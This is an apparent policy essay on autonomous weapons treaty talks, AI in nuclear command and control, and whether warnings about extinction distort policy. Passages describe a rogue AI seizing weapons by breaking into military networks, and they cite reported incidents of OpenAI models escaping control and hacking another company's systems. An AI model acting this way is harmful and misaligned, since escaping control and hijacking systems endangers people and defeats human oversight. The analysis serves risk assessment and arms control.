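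The effect could go either way, and even if Aguirre is right, calling the result existential would be a stretch. Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war. Aguirre himself calls instability a risk factor, meaning that it makes other catastrophes more likely, and that is a fair description of the danger. Critics who say autonomous weapons are a catastrophic risk at most are probably right about the direct harm, but the weapons could also start something much bigger.

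FLI's ban is aimed at weapons that target people, but the dangerous feedback Aguirre describes is between machines that fight other machines. A treaty that banned only weapons that target people could therefore leave two automated fleets able to start a war. Aguirre wants to keep most defences against missiles and drones legal and let negotiators decide on the weapons between those and the banned ones, though he notes that very good missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence.

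### Would armed machines make loss of control worse?

The motive objection assumes that the attacker is human. An AI system that had escaped human control might have a reason to fight everybody. A system that can act only through computers still has to hack other machines, or pay or deceive people, before it can use force. If an army's weapons can find and kill people on their own, the system would only need to get into the network that directs them.

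Recent events have made people more alert to the risk of losing control of AI systems. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as arguing in November that there was "no time to lose" because AI systems were showing that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The ICRC was talking about weapons, but it presumably had incidents like the OpenAI escapes in mind. The Spokesman-Review's *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV said in May that some autonomous weapons had advanced "practically beyond any human reach to govern them".

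An autonomous weapon that its own users can't predict is a serious battlefield hazard, but that is far from an AI takeover. A ban would also offer limited protection against a takeover, because a hostile AI that broke into a military network could fly remotely piloted drones as easily as autonomous ones. Remotely piloted weapons may even be easier to hijack, since they rely on a communication link, and Jones notes that a fully autonomous weapon can work without one. To deny an AI the use of force, an army would need weapons that somebody has to load, arm or launch by hand, which hardly anyone in the treaty campaign asks for. An AI as capable as the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear would presumably find another way to take over. A ban would help most against a less capable AI that could seize weapons but not invent them.

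Aguirre describes a problem that better engineering would not remove. Suppose a commander orders a massacre. If the weapon can refuse, its designers have built a machine that sometimes disobeys its owners, which is what people who worry about loss of control want to prevent. If it can't, no one is left who could refuse the order. Human soldiers have sometimes disobeyed such orders, and rulers have had to allow for that.

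Autonomous weapons might also cause an existential catastrophe by keeping a global dictatorship in power, though Aguirre does not develop this argument. A dictatorship normally falls if its soldiers stop obeying, but one with an army of machines might last indefinitely. Aguirre thinks autonomous weapons, lethal or not, could help governments subdue their own citizens, but he isn't sure whether they would make such states more stable. They might not, since rebels could buy drones too.

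### Practice for governing AI

FLI's remaining argument would hold even if autonomous weapons could never cause a global catastrophe. States racing to build these weapons face similar problems to states racing to build superintelligence. They neglect safety because they fear coming second, and secrecy and military rivalry make it hard to reach agreements. Aguirre thinks autonomous weapons are the easiest place to start, because the public dislikes them, most AI researchers oppose an arms race, and few companies were making money from them when he wrote. Jones writes that if states can't prevent the autonomous weapons race, it is "nearly impossible to see" how they would prevent a reckless race to build AI as capable as people.

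The commenter doubted that governments would learn much. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines already bans one simple autonomous weapon, and it is hard to name anything people have learned from it about governing AI. The commenter also expected the opportunity to close, because armies would defend the weapons more fiercely as the weapons became more useful. Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention as a model, and thought an agreement counts as a precedent only if the militaries involved have something to lose.

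Even if states fail to agree on autonomous weapons, they might still agree on superintelligence, because the incentives in the two races differ. An army that builds an obedient autonomous weapon gains an advantage, and other people bear most of the harm. Leaders buying drones therefore lack the selfish reason to stop that Browne sees in the superintelligence race.

### What the treaty campaign argues

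Few of the organisations that campaign for a treaty rely on existential-risk arguments. They usually start from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, but people have to apply them to a situation they understand. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) centres its case on this uncertainty. A commander can hardly judge whether an attack is proportionate without knowing what it will hit.

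The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects their users can't adequately predict or control, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that has campaigned for binding rules since 2013, wants much the same. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons addresses Aguirre's escalation problem better than FLI's focus on weapons that target people, because it could also cover machines that fight other machines.

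Accountability is another worry. A court can try a soldier who murders a prisoner, but if a machine kills a family because its software mistook them for fighters, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander can each blame somebody else. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said that objects can't "be held accountable when things go wrong", as quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

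The argument from dignity goes further, because it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. The Holy See, which represents the Pope in diplomacy, gave one version in a paper to the Geneva conference on 19 November 2026. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* reports its claims that war run by machines reduces "victims to data" and that moral judgement takes conscience as well as calculation. *Santa Sede*, a summary by the Latin American church network RIIAL, says the paper also argued that obeying the law of war is not enough, because the law does not settle whether anyone may hand the decision to kill to a machine. The Holy See appealed to the Martens clause, a provision in the law of war under which the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does.

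There are objections to each of these arguments. Tired and frightened soldiers also make mistakes, and FLI accepts that AI can help armies tell targets apart. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the legal argument against them would weaken and might even favor them. The commenter under Aguirre's post similarly argued that hard moral questions about a weapon are a reason to reject it only if its makers are likely to answer them worse than people do now. Aguirre replied that anyone who creates a new way to kill people has a legal duty to show that it is lawful. States could also address accountability by making the commander liable for whatever the weapon does. The Holy See wants something similar, with records that let investigators trace each decision.

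The dignity argument is the hardest to answer with evidence. It is also the easiest to reject outright, because someone who thinks only results matter will ask why a victim should care whether a person or a program chose them as a target.

It is also unclear how far autonomous weapons have already spread. The ICRC writes that they are "already a reality". IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that, according to experts, there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The accounts differ partly because of definitions, since a missile defence system can select and attack targets without human intervention. The rest of the difference is probably due to secrecy, and it is hard to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved the strike.

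### Why some states refuse

Governments that oppose a treaty have a practical reason for wanting these weapons, because a drone that needs no link to a pilot can keep working when an enemy jams such links. A rule that a person must approve every strike would therefore hurt an army most where the jamming is heaviest, and armies have learned to jam heavily in wars like the one in Ukraine. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told all branches of the armed forces to build AI and autonomy more fully into their planning.

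The United States wants guidelines without legal force and proposed drafting them over five years, while campaigners and the ICRC wanted a binding treaty in one year. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has warned against "quoting laws to men with swords". He was talking about international law in general, but the concern applies to this treaty, because law-abiding states would keep it and others might not. Aguirre calls it a straw man to object that a state would lose wars by giving up the weapons alone, since a treaty would bind every party. But a treaty would not ensure that every party complied, and inspectors would have trouble checking. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that does not can be the same machine with different software, so inspectors would have nothing like enriched uranium to look for.

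When the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, Russia objected that the text undermined the expert group already working on them in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. That group can act only by consensus, so states that object to new rules have good reason to prefer it. China supports a binding treaty "when conditions have matured". One French researcher quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* considers this position deliberately ambiguous.

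### The talks and the November 2026 outcome

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In 2020 Jones predicted that these talks would make incremental progress at best. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

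A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible set of rules for autonomous weapons, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group did not decide whether the rules should be binding. More than 70 states had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Support had hardly changed since the 2023 resolution, which passed by 164 votes to 5, but some of the opponents were new. In 2023 Israel and North Korea had abstained, and the United States, which has the world's most powerful military, had neither voted against nor abstained.

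The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the agenda by insisting that observers speak only at the end. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia wanted to stop the European Union from using the conference to condemn the war in Ukraine. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that they could not get consensus. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel led the resistance to a treaty.

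Early on 21 November the parties compromised. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the way to a binding treaty was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions have merit, because the parties had never before agreed to write an instrument, but any one of them can still insist in 2028 that it carry no legal force.

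Enough governments support a treaty to negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did over landmines in the 1990s. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel might still stigmatize the weapons, which Jones thinks is worth pursuing for its own sake. But such a treaty would do little about escalation between the great powers, the danger that Aguirre's calculations depend on.

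### Who uses existential language, and what it adds

News reports sometimes present these talks as a debate about humanity's survival. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) says Pope Leo and many advocacy groups have framed the issue as "an existential debate". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) says his predecessor, Pope Francis, addressed the "existential threat" of autonomous weapons in 2024. But the statement it quotes from Francis, that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", is a moral rule that a machine would break by choosing to kill even one person.

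Diplomats have been more careful. In their 2025 resolution, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the committee's members worried about an arms race, humanitarian crises, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war, escalation, and weapons reaching armed groups. The 2023 text was similar. These passages share much of Aguirre's argument about war but don't use his language about existential risk. In the remarks that Common Dreams quotes, Guterres told the Geneva conference that the weapons raise "humanitarian, legal, ethical, and security challenges". He came nearest to existential language in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Stop Killer Robots repeated the line to the General Assembly's committee a month later. But he went on to talk about life-and-death decisions,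 which soldiers make about individuals rather than humanity as a whole.

The Holy See's November paper, as RIIAL and Payne describe it, is also based on conscience, responsibility and dignity, but it warns that errors, cyberattacks or unexpected interactions between opposing algorithms could set off a rapid and uncontrollable escalation. Pope Francis came closer to the philosophers' meaning of existential risk in 2024, when he warned, speaking about AI in general, that people who could no longer make decisions about their own lives would face "a future without hope". Permanently losing that ability would fit Bostrom's definition even if nobody died.

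The campaign for a treaty would lose very little by dropping the word "existential", because the legal and moral arguments already justify everything the ICRC asks for, and they apply to a single sentry gun as much as to a swarm. Alone, the existential argument would justify a different treaty that limited mass-produced swarms and kept people in charge of any clash between the machines of nuclear-armed states, but might not restrict the sentry gun. The existential argument matters most to people like Aguirre's first readers, who have to choose between causes and want to know how large the stakes are.

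The most useful part of the existential-risk argument is its warning about escalation, which diplomats have already adopted. Even governments that doubt that a machine's victim loses any dignity, or that a treaty would restrain their enemies, don't want their own software to draw them into a war. The United States and Russia would be the most likely parties to such a war, so they have a selfish reason to accept some limits before 2028, even if they never accept the moral case.

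## Why keep AI out of nuclear command?

Even without launching a weapon itself, software could start a nuclear war by giving a leader bad information. A president who believes enemy missiles are on their way may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. People who want to keep AI out of nuclear command fear that it would make a mistaken launch more likely.

### From sensor to launch order

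Nuclear command differs by country but mostly follows the same sequence. Satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile launch, and radars pick up the missile once it climbs above the horizon. Analysts judge whether the signals are real and compare them with intelligence about what the other side's forces have been doing. If they believe an attack is under way, they alert the leader, and advisers set out the possible responses. The leader decides, officers check that the order is genuine and transmit it, and crews in silos, submarines and aircraft carry it out.

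A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half as long. A state that wants to launch its land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them has to detect the attack, decide how to respond, and launch within that time. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, which are hard to find, so its prime minister could wait before responding.

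AI could enter at any step.

| Step | What AI could do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classify signals from satellites and radars | Mistake a harmless event for an attack, or miss a real one |
| Intelligence analysis | Sift images and messages for signs that an enemy is preparing to strike | Find a pattern that isn't there, or fall for planted evidence |
| Decision advice | List responses and predict what the enemy would do next | Omit the best response, or present a guess as a forecast |
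| Transmission | Route messages, check orders and detect intruders | Block a genuine order or pass a forged one |
| Launch authority | Order a launch or choose the targets | Start a war that no person chose |

Nuclear command systems already contain a simple kind of AI, Alice Saltini wrote in 2023 for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank. It follows rules that programmers wrote and does poorly in situations they did not foresee. Nuclear-armed states are now considering neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead.

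The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear launch. Late in the Cold War it deployed a system named Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". If officers switched it on during a crisis, it would launch the Soviet arsenal more or less automatically once its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A few human operators remained in the process.

### Six routes to escalation

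Maas and colleagues look beyond the command system itself and describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely:

1. A state could let AI authorise launches, or draw up target lists that nobody checks.
2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave people less time to find mistakes. This could happen even before anybody deploys it, because a leader who believes that an enemy's AI is very fast may rush.
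3. Faults could spread from systems outside nuclear command, such as the electricity grid, intelligence computers or the platforms that carry warheads.
4. Disinformation made with AI could leave leaders unsure what is happening, and a third party could use it to provoke two rivals into war.
5. Hackers could use AI to attack nuclear command. A state might also mistake an intrusion into its conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear ones, because some systems serve both.
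6. Military AI could upset the balance between nuclear forces. If cheap autonomous drones could follow an enemy's missile submarines, a state might think it could destroy them before they retaliated, and be more tempted to strike first.

The evidence for these routes varies. Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating launch decisions. They also found no evidence that states were systematically using AI in cyberattacks, but that was before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

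A ban on AI launch authority would close only the first route, which governments seem least inclined to take. Also barring AI from warning and advice would slow decisions inside states' own command systems, but would not affect faked videos, hackers or drones that hunt submarines. Neither ban is likely to remove most of the nuclear danger from AI.

### Why almost every alarm would be false

Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days, it would detect the one real attack, almost certainly, and raise about 100 false alarms. So the chance that any particular alarm is real is

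(0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9999<sup>365</sup>, or about 3.6 per cent. The table shows how the first figure changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 9% |
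| False alarms become a hundred times rarer | 50% |
| A second, independent system with the same error rates must agree | 99% |
| A crisis raises the chance of attack to one in 1,000 that day | 91% |

Raising the detection rate from 99.9 to 100 per cent of attacks would barely make alarms more believable. Making false alarms rarer would help, and adding a second system would help far more, provided it made different mistakes from the first. Software that merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment could remove that advantage. If a tenth of the first system's false alarms also triggered the second, the chance that a double alarm was real would fall from 99 per cent to 9 per cent.

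A false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, because a leader would have good reason to believe it. But armies behave unusually in a crisis, which could confuse a system trained on peacetime data. If the crisis made false alarms ten times as common, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 91 per cent to 50.

### Speed and trust

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations between the two countries were very bad. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites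 had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

Petrov judged the alarm much as the calculation suggests he should have, by considering how likely a real attack was and whether an independent system had also detected one. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion, so nobody can be sure he prevented a war. The incident is also not a simple argument against AI, because no neural network was involved and a good one might have recognised that sunlight had caused the alarm.

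But a better machine can make its operators less careful. People tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that leaders under stress are prone to it, even though AI systems are known to sound confident when they are wrong.

The effect could cancel out a large technical improvement. Suppose the operators in the example recognise 95 per cent of false alarms, so the chance that one gets past them is about 0.18 per cent a year. Their government then buys an AI system that raises a tenth as many false alarms. If the operators trust it so much that they recognise only 20 per cent of these, the chance rises to about 0.29 per cent. The new system is safer only if they catch more than half of its false alarms, and they would have much less practice at this because false alarms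 would be rarer.

Speed makes over-trust worse, because an operator with no time to check must either accept the machine's answer or ignore it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software classified the plane as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that AI had shortened targeting decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She was talking about conventional strikes, but her point applies at least as strongly to a leader with ten minutes to decide on a nuclear strike.

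### No launch authority, or no AI at all?

Almost nobody in public life defends giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Governments and experts disagree about whether to use AI for warning and advice, where its mistakes could still mislead the people who decide whether to launch.

Saltini wants a moratorium, ideally by all nine nuclear-armed states, on neural networks in critical command systems. She argues that officers could not check a neural network's reasoning, because nobody can fully explain how it reaches its conclusions. The network can "hallucinate", for instance by mistaking unfamiliar atmospheric conditions for missiles. An enemy could corrupt its training data or learn how to fool it. And because there are no records of a large nuclear attack to train it on, developers would have to rely mostly on invented data.

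She illustrates this with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2029. An American neural network has detected test launches perfectly for four years. It then falsely detects a volley of missiles from Chinese submarines, and the Americans, who have no time to check, launch a counterattack.

The four perfect years in her story would be very weak evidence of safety. A system that gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 would have about an 86 per cent chance of getting through four years without one. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms were at least that rare, its operators would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. Engineers could run millions of simulated days instead, but the simulations would have the same problem as the training data.

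Saltini is less clear about when the moratorium should end. She first says that neural networks must be "fully explainable", which might never happen. Later she would accept either robust criteria for using them or substantial improvements in how well people can interpret and rely on them. The first condition could make the moratorium permanent, while the later ones would let each government decide that its own system was good enough.

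Her precedent is the American moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, which led the United States to support a treaty banning tests worldwide. But a ban on AI in nuclear command would be harder to verify, because seismometers can detect a nuclear test on the other side of the world, whereas no instrument can show that a foreign warning centre has installed a neural network. The treaty is also an imperfect success, since the US Senate refused to ratify it in 1999.

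Supporters of limited use think AI could prevent some of the mistakes Saltini fears. If it recognised sunlight on clouds, analysts would have fewer false alarms. If it identified a real launch sooner, or summarised the evidence faster, the leader would have more time to think. The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, also identifies opportunities to protect communications and early warning networks and to make planning more efficient. Keeping AI out would leave states with older systems, which have also given false alarms.

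Detecting missiles sooner with AI would help only if leaders kept the extra minutes. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a worry from a forum in December that AI in defence systems could leave decision-makers less time to defuse a crisis. AI could both add and remove time in the same war, if one state used it to detect missiles sooner and its enemy used it to plan a quicker attack.

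A compromise would be to let neural networks look for reasons to doubt an alarm but not to raise alarms themselves. An AI that could recognise sunlight on clouds could have backed up Petrov's judgement. An enemy might learn to make real missiles look harmless to it, so analysts would still need to be able to overrule it. This seems a better rule than barring all AI from early warning, though it would not prevent bad advice later in the sequence.

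Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, also does not call for a complete ban. He calls the principle of a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient", because states have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. He worries that an AI system could give commanders a list of options that leaves out creative ways to avoid a war. He wants the main nuclear-armed states to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to keeping people in effective control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants them to build automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits.

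Kimball's most valuable proposal, which has little to do with AI, is that states give up plans that require a prompt nuclear counterattack. A leader who could wait until a nuclear explosion was confirmed would have almost nothing to fear from a false alarm, whether a neural network or an old satellite had raised it. The state might lose its land-based missiles by waiting, but its submarine missiles would probably survive. Military planners have resisted this change for decades because they think an enemy who expects to destroy the land-based missiles on the ground has more reason to attack.

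### What governments have promised

The presidents of the United States and China made the best-known promise when they met on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (*On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

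The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still have kept it. The statement is also not a treaty, and neither government agreed to inspections.

Biden's own policy went further. His administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy required a person to take part in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, Common Dreams reported. "Informing" seems to include warning and advice. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three House members, including one Republican, introduced a bill to write this policy into law, but Congress did not pass it.

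The law that Congress did pass, Section 1638, is narrower. It makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It does not mention actions that inform those decisions, and it sets no penalties. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while people keep the final say over a launch.

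The Senate's draft defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year included a stronger rule. It would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That wording would leave a lot of room for argument over what is "appropriate". Senate Democrats blocked the whole bill in July 2026 in protest at the war with Iran, and the Senate had not moved it forward by the autumn, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

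The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. It demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems could not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding. Although nuclear-armed states disliked it, even this resolution would let them use AI for warning and advice under human supervision.

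The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a committee had approved the draft by 115 to 8 in November. Six of the nine states that voted against the final text have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, says every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

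These votes seem at odds with the governments' own promises. The resolution approvingly cites the American and Chinese statement and a French and British commitment to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", yet France and Britain voted against it. Since both already support human control, they more likely voted no because nuclear-armed states don't want other countries to set rules for their arsenals. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, similarly attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

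Support for the narrow demand has continued to grow. In October 2026 an Indian delegate, Manish Tewari, told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons altogether, called on nuclear-armed states to keep them under human control and warned about AI in command and early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

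### Could a nuclear war end humanity?

A large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the 1962 American war plan would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalled a projection of up to 600 million deaths worldwide once fallout had spread to neighbouring countries.

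These figures leave out the climate. In the 1980s, Carl Sagan and other scientists warned that burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail. They called this nuclear winter. In a 2022 study in the journal *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries. Assuming that countries would stop trading food, they estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia.

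Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise so high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 weapons. They found that most of the smoke would stay low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate would barely change. Robock and others replied that the simulation had burned a suburban area with too little fuel to represent a dense city. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how fiercely modern cities would burn and how many weapons would hit them, and nobody can test either.

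Around three billion people would survive even under the worst of these estimates. Some analysts cited by Maas and colleagues expect that humanity would survive a war that killed more than 99.99 per cent of people, leaving about 800,000. Others reply that the survivors might slowly die out or recover into a much worse society, and either outcome would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Extinction seems unlikely, as Ord also thinks, but nobody can rule out a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

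### Why today's AI is enough

The case for caution in nuclear command would hold even if humanity were certain to survive a nuclear war. Suppose one false alarm in a thousand led to such a war. With the warning system in the example, the chance of war would be about 0.0036 per cent a year. If the war killed five billion people, the expected toll would be about 180,000 deaths a year. If the critics of nuclear winter are right and it killed 300 million, the expected toll would still be about 11,000 a year. These figures are invented, but they show that a small increase in the chance of a mistaken launch would matter a great deal.

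The case also doesn't depend on predictions about superintelligence. An AI system that didn't seek power, improve itself or resist shutdown could still contribute to a mistaken launch if it made an occasional error and people believed it. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can accept this, since ordinary technology has already raised false alarms. Kimball does expect self-improving AI to increase the danger, and connecting nuclear forces to a system that pursued its own goals would be terrible, but a government that dismissed that possibility would still have reason to be careful.

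States would give up almost nothing under the narrow ban, because nobody needs a machine that can start a nuclear war. The wide ban could deprive them of a better warning system, so justifying it requires stronger evidence that operators would trust the AI too much. Governments could gather some of that evidence by running drills in which the AI is sometimes wrong and counting how often officers notice.

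Inspectors could not easily check either rule, since states keep their command software secret. Verification matters less here than for autonomous weapons, because a state that secretly gave its drones more autonomy might win battles, while one that secretly installed an unreliable warning system would risk its own cities. A government could therefore test its officers, keep its satellites and radars independent of each other and give its leader time to wait, even if its rivals did not.

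## Does talk of extinction distort policy?

The case for caution in nuclear command depends little on the idea that AI could end humanity, and diplomats working on autonomous weapons mostly avoid it. Campaigners for a halt to AI development can't avoid it as easily, because a halt is much harder to justify on the basis of lesser dangers. Some of their critics say that, whether or not the idea is true, talking about it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, helps the companies that repeat it, and tempts governments to act as they would in a war.

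### Present harms

Three days after the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). The four researchers, known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, liked some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms companies were already causing, and listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

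They also thought that talk of digital minds makes a program sound responsible for what it does, when the responsibility belongs to the company that built it. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what the models produce.

The word "imaginary" is harder to defend now that OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems. But the four researchers also wrote that the companies should bear the "onus of creating tools that are safe to use". This is the same burden-of-proof argument made for a halt, applied to different harms. Fear of extinction also doesn't have to shield companies from accountability, since Sanders's bill could send their executives to prison.

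Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

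People who read headlines about extinction rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. That is roughly what would happen if one reader in four moved up a point and the rest didn't change. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Participants in the third study thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

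One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the same correction. When the third study repeated the question with more people, those who had read about extinction gave ratings 0.11 points higher. The P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so this study could have missed a small fall but probably not one of 0.42.

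This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public care less about bias or lost jobs, but it can't show what happens in a legislature. Readers can worry about both, but a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on discrimination by hiring software. Researchers generally survey officials separately from the public, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* explains, but even a survey of officials would record their opinions, not how they divide their time. Testing properly whether the warnings distort policy would require comparing hearings, bills and budgets from before and after they spread.

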